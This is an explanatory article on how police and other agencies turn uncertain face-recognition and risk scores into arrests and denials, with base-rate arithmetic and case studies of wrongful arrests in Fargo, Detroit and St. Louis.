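# How Institutions Turn Uncertain AI Scores into Arrests, Denials and Strikes

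## How a Score Becomes a Yes-or-No Act

Police forces, welfare agencies, health insurers and armies use software to sort people, claims and objects. The software usually produces a score, which is a number or rank that expresses likeness or estimated risk. A face recognition program rates how alike two photographs are, and a fraud model rates how closely a benefit claim resembles past claims that turned out to be fraudulent. Scores vary by degree, but most of the acts that follow from them are categorical actions, which somebody either takes or does not take. Officers arrest a man or leave him alone, an insurer pays for another week of care or stops paying, and a pilot releases a bomb or keeps it on the plane.

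An institution has to turn an uncertain score into a yes or a no before acting on it, and usually does so through a series of small steps, most of them sensible on their own. In a Fargo case, such a series led from a face match to the months Angela Lipps spent in jail. Similar series lead to stopped benefits and air strikes.

### The chain from score to act

The usual steps are, in order, a score, a threshold or ranked list, a label, a referral, an authorisation, an act and an appeal. Police face searches are a convenient example because agencies have documented many of these steps.

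An officer submits a probe image, perhaps a still from a shop camera, and the program scores its likeness to each face in a database. Two settings then control what the officer sees. One is the number of top matches that a search returns, and the other is the threshold, the score a face must reach to appear among the candidates. Britain's National Physical Laboratory describes both in its report on a system from the company Idemia (NPL, 2025). Somebody chooses these settings before anyone knows which crime or suspect they will apply to. A face that barely cleared the threshold can then look the same to the next person in the chain as one that cleared it easily.

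Thresholds in other fields may have even less to do with evidence. A fraud office with time for 500 investigations a month can set its threshold at the 500th-highest score without estimating how likely fraud is at that score.

American police systems typically return a ranked list of candidate faces. In an affidavit from the files of NACDL (2019), the US association of criminal defence lawyers, a technical expert described lists of up to a few hundred candidates; the New York Police Department's system produced 200 or more. The agency's settings determine whether the list shows scores. The officer who ran the search then decides which photograph, if any, is a likely match (Garvie, 2023). That decision reduces the list to a single "match", and the file may not record any hesitation between candidates.

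The person who made the label then refers the case to someone else. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center, a state office that runs searches for other agencies, provides results only as investigative leads, which police may use to start inquiries but not as proof of identity. The US Department of Justice likewise recommends that a search result should not be the sole basis for an identification or for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. SWGDE, a working group on digital evidence, also holds that candidates from a search do not amount to a positive identification. These rules are good, but they share a weakness. The warning has the same wording on every result, so an investigator cannot judge from it whether a particular lead is strong or weak.

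Someone with formal power must authorise the act, such as a judge who signs a warrant, a medical director who signs a denial, or a commander who approves a target. These people often work from a summary written by someone who wanted approval. Much also depends on the default, which is what happens to a case if the reviewer does nothing further. An overworked caseworker will let payments stop if they are set to end on Friday unless someone objects, but will let them continue if stopping them requires a signature.

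The people who carry out the act may have little more than an instruction and a name or location. Where an appeal is possible, the person harmed usually has to bring it, and may have to argue against reasons that are no longer in the file. Appeals are also one of the main ways an institution learns about its false positives, the cases a system wrongly flags. If a wronged claimant gives up, the case may therefore stay in the records as a correct detection.

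### Uncertainty absorption

*Organizations*, March and Simon's 1958 classic of management theory, calls this loss of evidence "uncertainty absorption". It occurs when one member of an organisation draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence or the doubts behind it. The recipient cannot check the inference and can only decide how far to trust the person who made it. This is normal practice, because an organisation would never finish anything if every manager reread every file. But it gives power to the person who does it, since colleagues further along will treat that person's conclusion as a fact.

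A software threshold absorbs uncertainty much as a clerk does, but a manager can ask the clerk how sure she was. With a threshold, the manager can find out only if the system stores the score and somebody passes it on.

*Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that some experts don't state their uncertainty explicitly because they feel it would convey more precision than they have, which leaves decision-makers to guess how strong the evidence is. A number can also mislead. The NACDL affidavit gives "Match 96.03%" as an example of what an analyst may see. Data & Society's *The Inescapability of Uncertainty* compares such precision to a bathroom scale that measures to the nearest ounce. The reading may be exact, but the owner can't tell from it whether a lost pound is meaningful or a random fluctuation.

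The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann devoted a chapter of *Organization and Decision* (2018) to uncertainty absorption. Åkerstrøm Andersen's *The Undecidability of Decision* (2001) builds on Luhmann's work to explain why a chain of steps can be so compelling to the people inside it. An organisation that faces a choice too large to settle can divide it into smaller ones. A tunnel between Elsinore and Helsingborg, for example, is too big to decide on, but a study of whether one is technically possible is easy to approve. After enough such steps, the tunnel looks almost like a logical consequence of the earlier decisions. Organisations can also treat a matter as already decided, so that only the formalities remain.

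In a face search, this would mean that nobody ever decides to arrest a stranger because of a likeness. One officer runs a search, another writes up the result, a third applies for a warrant and a judge signs it. Åkerstrøm Andersen's argument is theoretical, without measurements, but it is a reason to check case files for the point, if any, at which somebody asked whether the evidence as a whole was enough.

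Keeping the scores on record would help, though perhaps less than hoped. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review of research on software built from large language models (the kind of program behind chatbots), found little evidence on what institutions do with information about uncertainty once it leaves the technical system. Even when audit records include that information, the research gives limited guidance on how it should change a review threshold or the conditions of use.

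### Why a similarity score is not a probability of identity

"Match 96%" does not mean there is a 96% chance that two photographs show the same person. In Popular Science's *Facial recognition still can’t prove someone’s identity*, Marios Savvides, who directs a biometrics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, described a typical result: a top match at 89 percent, another at 85, and so on down the list. The candidates are different people, so at most one of them is the person in the picture. Probabilities of identity could not total more than 100%, but the first two scores alone total 174%.

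The score depends on two photographs, but the probability that they show the same person also depends on how many other faces the program searched and how likely the culprit was to be in the database. That likelihood is a base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing being looked for is present.

In a hypothetical example, a database holds 10 million faces, and the program wrongly declares a match once in every million comparisons between different people. Each search produces 10 false matches on average. If the culprit is in the database half the time, and the program finds a culprit who is there 90% of the time, each search also produces 0.45 true matches on average. Over 1,000 searches, the police get 450 true matches and 10,000 false ones, so about 4% of the matches are true.

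Testers publish figures like the 90% in this example. In a report on a second system, from the company Cognitec, NPL (2025) gives accuracy as a true positive identification rate, which is how often a search finds a person who is in the database. An investigator who has a match needs to know what share of matches are correct, and the two numbers can be as far apart as 90% and 4%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer by another route:

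odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if same person ÷ chance of a match if different people)

Before the search, the chance that any given face in the database belongs to the culprit is one in 20 million. A match is 900,000 times as likely for the right person as for a wrong one (0.9 divided by one millionth). Multiplying these gives odds of 0.045 to 1 that the matched person is the culprit, or a probability of about 4%. So even though a match raises the odds 900,000-fold, it is still wrong about 96% of the time.

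Changing the assumptions changes the result enormously:

| Faces in database | False matches | Culprit in database | False matches per search | True matches per search | Share of matches that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 per million comparisons | 50% | 10 | 0.45 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 1 per million comparisons | 50% | 0.01 | 0.45 | 98% |
| 10 million | 1 per billion comparisons | 50% | 0.01 | 0.45 | 98% |
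| 10 million | 1 per billion comparisons | 1% | 0.01 | 0.009 | 47% |

The best real systems have error rates far lower than one in a million, so the 4% is not an estimate of how often police matches are right. But even with a low error rate, the chance that a match is right still depends on the base rate. If the police mostly search for people who are not in the database, a match from a program a thousand times better would be right only about half the time.

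Many real systems also return a ranked list whether or not any face on it is a convincing match. On a list of 200 different people, at least 199 are wrong even if the search works perfectly, and all 200 are wrong if the culprit is not in the database. When a program picks the closest faces out of 10 million, even the wrong people will resemble the culprit, so a detective or witness who then notices the resemblance adds very little evidence. Slides for lawyers from Courthouse Libraries BC, a Canadian law library service, list an increased risk of mistaken eyewitness identification among the problems with such leads.

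Evidence that has nothing to do with the face does help. Suppose phone records put the matched person near the shop at the time of the theft. If the real culprit would certainly have such a record, and only one in a hundred innocent matches would, the odds that the matched person is the culprit rise from 0.045 to 4.5, a probability of 82%. This arithmetic is the reason for the rule that a match is only a lead.

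### How sure is sure enough

Whether 82% is enough depends on the act. Let *p* be the probability that the thing looked for is really present, C1 the cost of acting wrongly and C2 the cost of wrongly not acting. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1, because it does harm only when the flag is false. Holding back has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Acting is the cheaper choice only if

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

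The same match can justify inquiries without justifying an arrest. If a wrongful arrest is nine times as bad as a missed one, police need to be at least 90% sure before making an arrest, so the person with the phone record should stay free while they look further. If police only want to check discreetly where someone was that day, the harm of checking an innocent person may be a small fraction of the harm of missing a guilty one, and even a 4% match can justify the check.

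A similarity threshold alone can't show whether a score meets the rule. The rule requires a certain probability, but the threshold is set in units of likeness, and converting likeness into probability requires a base rate. The person who set the threshold also may not have known what act would follow.

The rule is hard to apply honestly because the costs have no common unit and fall on different people. When an agency wrongly stops a benefit, the claimant bears most of C1, while C2, the money lost to undetected fraud, comes out of the agency's budget. An agency that counts only its own losses will set a very low bar for acting and may think it has been rational. Many people also hold, on principle, that the state should not jail someone on a statistical likelihood, whatever the expected costs, unless it has evidence about that person in particular. They can still use the rule as a minimum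 requirement.

C1 accounts for irreversibility. An act is irreversible to the extent that a later correction cannot undo its harm. An agency can repay a withheld benefit with interest but cannot give back the flat the claimant lost in the meantime, and a court can release a prisoner but cannot return the months spent in prison. After a lethal strike on the wrong house, a correction can undo almost none of the harm.

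Suppose a wrongful act does 90 units of harm (C1) and a wrongful failure to act does 10 (C2). The bar for acting is then a 90% probability that the act is right. Suppose also that a successful appeal would undo 80 of the 90 units. If every wronged person appealed promptly and won, the average harm from a wrongful act would fall to 10 and the bar would drop to 50%. If only one in ten did so, the average harm would be 82 and the bar would still be about 89%. So an institution cannot defend a low bar by pointing to a right of appeal that few people use.

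Not acting can also be irreversible. A violent suspect may attack again before the police finish checking, and the rule accounts for this with a larger C2. But the rule never justifies ignoring a less harmful option that was available.

A reversible first step is often that option. With the same losses as before and a probability of 60%, acting at once has an expected loss of 36, and doing nothing has an expected loss of 6. A phone call that settles the question for a loss of 1 is better than both. Real checks are less conclusive and delay does some harm, but even a quite imperfect check can still be the better choice. The danger, as in Åkerstrøm Andersen's tunnel, is that a later official reads a temporary, precautionary suspension of payments as a sign that something must have been wrong with the claim.

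### What an approval rate can show

Institutions often answer worries about machine error by pointing to the human who reviews each case. That review can fail through automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, despite contrary evidence. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, which they liken to complacency and plausibly associate with negligence, the reviewer never consults contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, the reviewer knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. Putting the evidence on the reviewer's screen may therefore correct the weak form but do nothing about the strong one.

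Rubber-stamping means approving an output when the reviewer would have approved a wrong one just as readily. Automation bias can cause it, but so can a quota. A reviewer who has ninety seconds per file and no access to the underlying records may distrust the machine and still be unable to tell its right outputs from its wrong ones.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, though critics often cite it as proof. If a machine is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer approves those 990 and overrides the other 10, deciding against the machine's recommendation. A reviewer who approves everything approves all 1,000. Their approval rates, 99% and 100%, are nearly the same, even though the first reviewer caught every error and the second caught none.

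Overrides do not prove that the review works, either. A reviewer who rejects 10 of the 1,000 cases at random also approves 99%, but catches on average only 0.1 of the 10 errors. Another reviewer with the same approval rate might catch 5 errors and wrongly override 5 correct outputs. The quality of the review depends on how many of the 10 errors the reviewer catches and how many correct outputs the reviewer overrides.

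A second reviewer helps only if they judge independently of the first. The Courthouse Libraries BC slides include a second reviewer as the last step of a face search and suggest that lawyers ask whether this person knew the first reviewer's decision. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, 4% get past both, but if the second simply goes along with the first, 20% do, even though the file shows two signatures.

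Measuring the catch rate takes more effort than counting approvals, because someone has to establish which outputs were wrong. In the example, an auditor who re-examines a random 100 of the 1,000 cases will find one error on average, and about a third of the time will find none. An agency can measure the rate faster by adding cases with known errors to the queue, as long as reviewers cannot recognise them and somebody stops the wrongly approved ones before anyone acts on them.

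## Fargo: A Face Match That Led to Months in Jail

On 14 July 2025 a US Marshals task force arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee, where she was babysitting, for bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota. Lipps, then a 49-year-old grandmother, says she had never been to North Dakota. She was released from jail on 24 December, after bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. She has since sued the city and a detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. The city denies her allegations, and no court had ruled on them by early December 2026. Much of the evidence about what Heck knew therefore comes from one side, though both sides largely agree on the order of events.

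### The picture on the card

In April and May 2025 a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in the Fargo area, according to the police file used for InForum's *AI error jails innocent grandmother for months in Fargo fraud case* (2026). The police had security footage of the woman and the photograph on a fake ID. Jay Greenwood, later Lipps's public defender, describes the footage in Fox News' *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother* as poor stills from badly placed cameras.

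Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar fraud. Their intelligence unit ran the ID photograph through Clearview AI, a commercial program that searches billions of pictures scraped from the internet. In *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, Sottile reports that the department described the result as "a potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps".

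Even a perfect match would not have shown who was at the bank counter, because a forger can put anyone's photograph on a fake card. Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, made this point in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*. A forger has a reason to choose a photograph that resembles the person who will carry the card, since a bank clerk may compare the two. It is still unclear whether the photograph on this card was of Lipps or a lookalike.

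West Fargo's officers knew which picture they had searched, and they decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. They shared the result with Fargo at its request. Their chief, Pete Nielsen, explains in KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* that the other agency is then responsible for investigating the lead and deciding about charges. This division of labour is reasonable if the other agency knows what it has received. West Fargo could have told Fargo in two sentences which picture it had searched and that its own detectives had not found enough evidence to charge anyone, but it is not clear whether it told Fargo either of these things.

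### The photographs nobody sent

Fargo's detectives wrongly believed that the surveillance photographs of the woman had also been sent for a face search at the North Dakota State and Local Intelligence Center, the state office that Fargo police normally rely on for these searches (KFGO, 2026). They also assumed that the ID in West Fargo's search was the one used in a Fargo fraud on 9 May, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. If they had been right, a search of the woman's own face would have backed up the search of her card, but by the chief's account they had only the single search of the card.

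Zibolski learned of the mistake on 19 March 2026, about ten months after the frauds, and sent the photographs to the state centre. By his press conference five days later, the centre had returned other potential suspects. These are also only leads, but detectives could have had them before anyone asked for a warrant. An email in May 2025 asking the centre what it had found would have revealed that it had not received the photographs.

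Lipps's complaint does not quite fit this explanation. She alleges that Heck received results pointing to her from both West Fargo and the state centre (Carmenaty, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest*). If she is right, the chief's account is incomplete. The centre's records should show whether it sent Heck such results.

### The detective, the prosecutor and the judge

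Heck looked at Lipps's social media accounts and her Tennessee driving licence photograph, then wrote in the charging document that she appeared to be the suspect based on her facial features, body type and hair. Lipps's complaint alleges that she and the woman on film differ in build, facial features and tattoos, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

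The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because a resemblance adds little evidence when a program found it by searching billions of photographs. Heck needed another kind of evidence, and the licence offered a lead, because it showed that Lipps lived more than a thousand miles away. Zibolski has said that detectives took other investigative steps, but he would not describe them while the case was open. Lipps says nobody from the Fargo police called her.

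Detectives may have good reason not to phone a suspect, who could destroy evidence or disappear, but they could have called the police in Lipps's home town or asked for a subpoena for her bank records, which she could not have destroyed. In A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026), Eric Rice, one of her lawyers, suggests showing eyewitnesses a photo line-up. That would have been a poor check here, since a bank clerk might also have picked Lipps because she resembled the culprit. Nate Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union, who counts 14 known wrongful arrests after face searches, says in the same article that the police had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA. If so, comparing them with Lipps's would have given far better evidence than anyone's judgment that the faces matched.

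Fargo police sent the file to the Cass County State's Attorney, the local prosecutor, on 2 June. On 1 July, according to the police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026), the prosecutor's office issued charges, and a judge reviewed the case, signed a warrant and authorised extradition. Lipps faced eight felony counts, the most serious carrying up to ten years in prison.

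She alleges that Heck did not disclose that the match came from a fake ID, or that police should treat such matches only as leads. If that is true, the prosecutor could not have learned either fact from the file. But the office had four weeks to ask the detective which picture the software had matched and what evidence showed that a woman from Tennessee was in Fargo on those days. The State's Attorney, Kim Hegvik, did not answer questions about the charges for WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*, so it is not known what her office asked.

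The judge was in a weaker position, because a judge considering a warrant usually relies on the officer's sworn account and makes no inquiries. The judge can reject an application with too little evidence, but has little chance of noticing what the officer left out. Still, the judge could at least have asked the same question about travel before authorising extradition from another state.

### 163 days

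The marshals had a signed warrant but had played no part in the fraud investigation. Greenwood says Lipps told the authorities from the beginning that she had never been to North Dakota, but nobody holding her in Tennessee was responsible for checking this. A court there appointed her a lawyer for the extradition process, and she learned that she would have to go to North Dakota to fight the charges.

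Counting the days between the dates in the police timeline gives a rough idea of where the time went:

| Period in 2025 | Days | Where Lipps was | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July to 20 October | 98 | Tennessee jail | Probation and extradition matters; cause of the delay unclear |
| 20 to 30 October | 10 | Tennessee jail | Cass County knows she is available for transport |
| 30 October to 5 December | 36 | Cass County Jail | The prosecutor's office knows she is there; the detective, by the police account, does not |
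| 5 to 19 December | 14 | Cass County Jail | Her lawyer produces evidence and arranges an interview |
| 19 to 24 December | 5 | Cass County Jail | Police interview her, prosecutors drop the case and the jail releases her |

Fargo may not be responsible for all of the first 108 days. Lipps acknowledges in her complaint that she was in jail while Tennessee authorities resolved alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct. Zibolski's successor, Travis Stefonowicz, told Fox News that she was held on a probation violation. He also said his department could not determine whether the delay came from that or from her fighting extradition, which Greenwood says she did. But InForum reports that the jail booked her as a fugitive from North Dakota and held her without bail for that reason. Her lawyers told Sottile they had seen a 14 July email informing various North Dakota law enforcement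 personnel of the arrest. The Fargo charges therefore account for at least the 55 days in Cass County and an unknown share of the first 108.

Lipps stayed in jail for the next 36 days because she could not pay a $100,000 bond. When the Cass County Jail books someone on a Fargo warrant, its staff tell the prosecutor's office but not the police. The police say the detective who might have checked her story did not know she was there. The prosecutor's office knew but did not tell him until 5 December.

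Greenwood asked for her bank records at once. They showed that at the time of the frauds she was depositing Social Security cheques and buying cigarettes and pizza in and around her home town, more than 1,200 miles from Fargo. But he did not tell the prosecutor about them until 12 December, six weeks after her first court appearance. Checking where she had been was slow for a defendant in a jail halfway across the country, though it looks trivial in hindsight. That is a reason to expect the police to do it before an arrest. After the interview on 19 December, the detective, the prosecutor and the judge took four days to agree to dismiss the case.

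The dismissal was without prejudice, so prosecutors can file the charges again. Lipps says that she lost her home, her car and her dog while she was in jail, and that she left with four cents and no winter coat. Zibolski disputes part of this. He says that a detective offered her a hotel room and a ride home, which she declined, and that she never asked for the winter clothing the jail keeps for people it releases. Dane DeKrey, another of her lawyers, complains in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) that nobody has formally withdrawn the suspicion against her.

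### The police account

When the case became public in March 2026, Zibolski said he did not believe his department had made mistakes. He argued that the case was not based on face recognition alone. He said the State's Attorney had reviewed it and found probable cause, and that a judge had agreed, issued the warrant and authorised extradition, "which doesn't happen in every case". The mayor, Tim Mahoney, also told KFGO that the warrant showed a court had found probable cause.

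The argument has some legal weight. Probable cause is well short of proof, so police who arrest on it will sometimes arrest innocent people. A judge's warrant also gives an American officer considerable protection from a suit like this one, but much less if the officer misled the judge or left out something important. It therefore matters a great deal whether Heck disclosed where the match came from.

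The approvals by the prosecutor and the judge are weak evidence that the match was sound, because both relied on a file the police had written. The department also did not know who had run the face search when Zibolski defended the safeguards around it. KVRR reports that the department first attributed the search to the state centre.

He changed his position on 24 March, after learning about the unsent photographs. "There were steps that we overlooked," he told reporters. He said a supervisor might have suggested further checks before the file went to the prosecutor. He said he had found no malicious or intentional conduct so far, and attributed the errors to "a lack of knowledge or maybe an oversight". He also said that nobody at executive level had known about West Fargo's software, and that he would not have allowed its use if they had.

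Zibolski apologised to the public for any loss of trust. He did not apologise to Lipps because, he said, the investigation was still open. Police believed that an organised group was training people, almost all of them women, to carry out such frauds. They had one person from New Jersey in custody, and Zibolski said they did not yet know who else was involved. Lipps's bank records cannot rule out every possible role in such a group. But the detective identified her in the charging document as the woman in the footage, and police have not publicly described evidence of any other role.

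Despite the admission of errors, by mid-November 2026 the city had asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit with prejudice, which would prevent Lipps from bringing it again. Its lawyers deny all of her allegations, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### Fargo's new policy

Lipps alleges that Fargo had no policy, training or supervision for face recognition at the time, whereas West Fargo restricted the software to trained officers and prohibited arrests based only on a match. Stefonowicz's explanation for the missing policy is that Fargo does not run face searches itself. Zibolski issued a temporary directive on 20 March 2026, and five days later the department published Policy 610, the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026). Its clauses are as follows:

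| Clause | Rule | Bearing on the Lipps case |
|---|---|---|
| 610.1–610.2 Purpose and policy | Officers may use face recognition only to develop leads. The policy does not cover unlocking devices, controlling access or redacting video. | West Fargo had already called the match a lead |
| 610.3 Chief | The chief or a delegate must approve any system before the department uses it | The chief did not know about West Fargo's system |
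| 610.4 Coordinator | The head of criminal investigations audits searches and case outcomes monthly and confirms that users have had training | An audit might have caught the error, perhaps after the arrest |
| 610.5 Permitted uses | Detectives may try to identify suspects in felonies and serious misdemeanours if other methods have failed. They may also identify victims, the dead and, with the coordinator's approval, others. Patrol officers must ask through their superiors. | Bank fraud would qualify |
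| 610.6 Requests | A supervisor reviews each request, which must give reasons and a case number. Officers should submit all images from an incident. | Addresses the unsent photographs |
| 610.7 Results | A match is not an identification, and officers may not act on it alone. They must record who ran the search, the number of leads and the other evidence. A supervisor reviews the case before it goes to a prosecutor. | Adds a reviewer who can ask about travel |
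| 610.8 Privacy | Without a warrant or an emergency, officers may not record where people reasonably expect privacy | None |
| 610.9 Prohibitions | No targeting by race, sex or other protected traits, no harassment and no use outside law enforcement. No arrest or probable cause on a match alone. No searches through other police forces or private companies. | Would have ruled out the West Fargo search |
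| 610.10–610.11 Release and retention | Public records law governs release, and the department deletes unmatched images on a schedule | None |
| 610.12 Training | Training should cover the technology's limits, how to interpret results, and automation bias, among other topics | Zibolski suspected a lack of knowledge |

The supervisor's review before a case goes to the prosecutor is probably the most useful change, because it happens before any harm and the supervisor must look for independent evidence. The ban on acting "solely" on a match is weaker than it sounds, because Heck had also compared photographs, and Zibolski, who denied any mistakes, could say that face recognition was not the only basis for the case. The policy's examples of further evidence include bank records, phone data and "review of open social media accounts", which Heck had already done. A supervisor who accepted that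 review as independent evidence could have approved the Lipps file.

The permanent policy has other gaps. Officers "should" submit all their images, while most of the rules on results use "shall". The temporary directive required a unit commander to approve each search, but the permanent policy lets a unit supervisor approve it and then notify the commander. No clause requires officers seeking a warrant to tell the judge which picture the program matched. The policy sends all searches to state and federal centres, but Nielsen says the state's software is similar to West Fargo's. A state analyst who received only the card could have produced the same lead.

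The policy also does nothing about people who are already in jail. Separately, Fargo's investigators now check the local booking roster every day for names from their cases. That might have saved Lipps most of the 36 days, but it would not have helped while she was in Tennessee, because she was not on the Cass County roster.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

West Fargo's detectives correctly decided that they had too little evidence to charge anyone, but this didn't protect Lipps once the match had gone to Fargo. Something similar seems to have happened at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025. Sottile recounts that an AI security system flagged a student's empty crisp packet as a possible gun, and that armed police handcuffed and searched the student. Reviewers had reportedly cancelled the alert, but the police came anyway.

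If that is right, the reviewers caught the error, and the case would count as a success in an audit of their catch rate. But the cancellation was a separate message from the alert, and a cancellation only helps if it reaches everyone acting on the alert. A school could avoid the problem by holding each alert until a reviewer confirms it, but that would delay the call to the police when the gun is real.

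## Detroit and Britain: Rules and Thresholds for Police Face Matches

Nobody knows how often American police arrest someone on a face match with as little other evidence as Fargo had against Angela Lipps. The best evidence comes from reporters who asked police departments for their files. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) used contracts, news stories and records requests to identify 75 departments that use face recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, but 17 of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests violated the departments' own policies.

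The result is a share of departments, not of arrests, and a single uncorroborated arrest could put a department among the 15. The 23 departments may also be better or worse than the 52 that shared nothing or kept poor records. The files do show that the practice was common among the departments whose work could be checked. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

In several of the cases, officers had compared the photographs themselves or shown the suspect's picture to a witness, which many officers would call corroboration.

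### Fifteen known wrongful arrests

In January 2025 the Post knew of eight people whom American police had wrongly arrested after a face search. The latest published count is fifteen, from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in July 2026 for Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman suing over his arrest. The complaint does not name Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose Kentucky lawsuit became important in November 2026, or "Nick", a 38-year-old father arrested in Jacksonville. Payne (2026) reported Nick's case in September in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. If neither man is already among the fifteen, the total is at least seventeen.

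Counts of wrongful arrests involving facial recognition also differ by source. In April 2026, Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* described a Nevada case as at least the twelfth such arrest. The ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* listed the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail on Maryland charges, as the fourteenth.

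A mistaken arrest can also follow a correct match. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after face recognition software correctly identified him as the man in a bank's video. The bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque, so more accurate software would not have prevented the arrest.

Dividing the fifteen wrongful arrests by the number of searches can't show that the technology is extremely safe, because both numbers are incomplete. Most departments do not have to report their searches, and few keep records of them. The count of wrongful arrests includes only those in which somebody found out about the software, prosecutors dropped the case, and a lawyer or reporter made it public, which can take years. St. Louis police arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, and his case became public in January 2025. Kimberlee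 Williams was arrested in June 2021, and her case became public almost five years later.

Many defendants never learn that face recognition software picked them out. For The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), reporters asked more than 100 departments for records, and 30 provided arrest records, covering more than 1,000 investigations. Officers often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means" or credited a human witness. In Coral Springs, Florida, the department added a message to each search result: "Please do not document this investigative lead." A Louisiana detective swore that "a credible source" had pointed to Quran Reid, who spent six days in jail, but the source was a face recognition program.

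An error rate can't be calculated even for Miami, which has unusually good data. The Washington Post found that the city's police had made 2,500 searches over four years, and that the investigations had led to at least 186 arrests and over 50 convictions. The arrests that had not led to convictions were not necessarily mistakes, since prosecutors drop cases for many reasons and some cases may still have been open. Some of the convictions may also have been wrong. In New Jersey, Francisco Arteaga won a ruling that he was entitled to information about the search that had helped identify him. The New York police, who had run the search, refused to hand over the information, and prosecutors reduced the charges. By then Arteaga had spent four years in jail awaiting trial. He says he pleaded guilty to robbery to get back to his children, and he maintains that he is innocent. Even if he is, no count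 of wrongful arrests would include him.

### How a line-up repeats the match

Detroit police mistakenly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from an expensive shop, and held him for about thirty hours. Jennifer Coulson, a Michigan state examiner, had chosen his face from hundreds of photographs that the state's software returned. She explained under oath in 2023 that she had "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and the thickness of his lips. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for Williams, states that Detroit officers later admitted the computer had got it wrong.

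According to The New York Times, which made the case public in 2020, the state's report included a warning that the result was only an investigative lead and not probable cause. Detroit detectives then sought more evidence by showing a security contractor for the shop six photographs, including Williams's. She picked him, but she had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the video. On paper, the detectives now had a lead and a witness, which is roughly what a "lead only" policy requires.

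A line-up is a poor test of a suspect found by face search. Police normally put a suspect among "fillers", people they know to be innocent, who look broadly like the suspect. If they suspect an innocent man because his car was near the shop, there is no particular reason for him to look like the thief, so a witness who remembers the thief is unlikely to prefer him to the fillers. But if a program has searched millions of faces for the one most like the thief's, even an innocent suspect will look like the thief. The fillers are chosen to resemble the suspect, so they probably look less like the thief than he does. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitnesses, told the Post that police may effectively "trick" a witness this way. "Of course they're going to pick him," he said.

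A witness's line-up pick can be much weaker evidence when a face search chose the suspect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose witnesses pick the real culprit 60% of the time. They pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police chose him for reasons unrelated to his looks, but 50% of the time if a face search chose him. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six in the ordinary line-up, but by only 1.2 in the one built on a face match. A detective who began at even odds should be 86% sure of guilt after a pick in the first line-up and 55% sure after a pick in the second, though the witness may be equally confident in both.

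Police have long had rules against a different problem, officers steering witnesses. In the Gatlin case, an officer steered a witness toward a man whom a face search had returned as a possible match. Someone had beaten a security guard so badly on a train platform that he remembered almost nothing. A detective ran a blurry image of a man in a hood and surgical mask through a database of local mugshots, and Gatlin was among the results. When the guard was shown six photographs, he first put Gatlin's in the discard pile and pointed to another man. The officers did not accept this, and one encouraged him to imagine the two men in stocking caps. When the guard then chose Gatlin, the officer told him to circle the photograph and sign it. That identification was the only evidence in the complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he removed an ankle monitor while on release. Prosecutors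 dropped the case after a judge watched the recording and excluded the identification.

An officer who runs a line-up without knowing which photograph shows the suspect cannot nudge the witness towards it. But a lookalike picked out by face recognition would still resemble the culprit more closely than the other five people shown.

### Detroit's new rules

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to change its procedures. Police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed by a line-up. They must have independent evidence linking a person to the crime before putting that person's photograph in a line-up. The city also agreed to train officers on the technology's risks and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used a match to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

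The rule on line-ups matters most because it removes the step that had made a lead look like enough evidence for an arrest. The Dillon complaint names only one other jurisdiction, Indiana, with the same prohibition. It says that in more than half of the fifteen known cases, police showed a photo line-up to a witness who picked the wrong person. An ordinary ban on arrests based "solely" on a match would not have stopped those arrests, because police also had the witness's identification.

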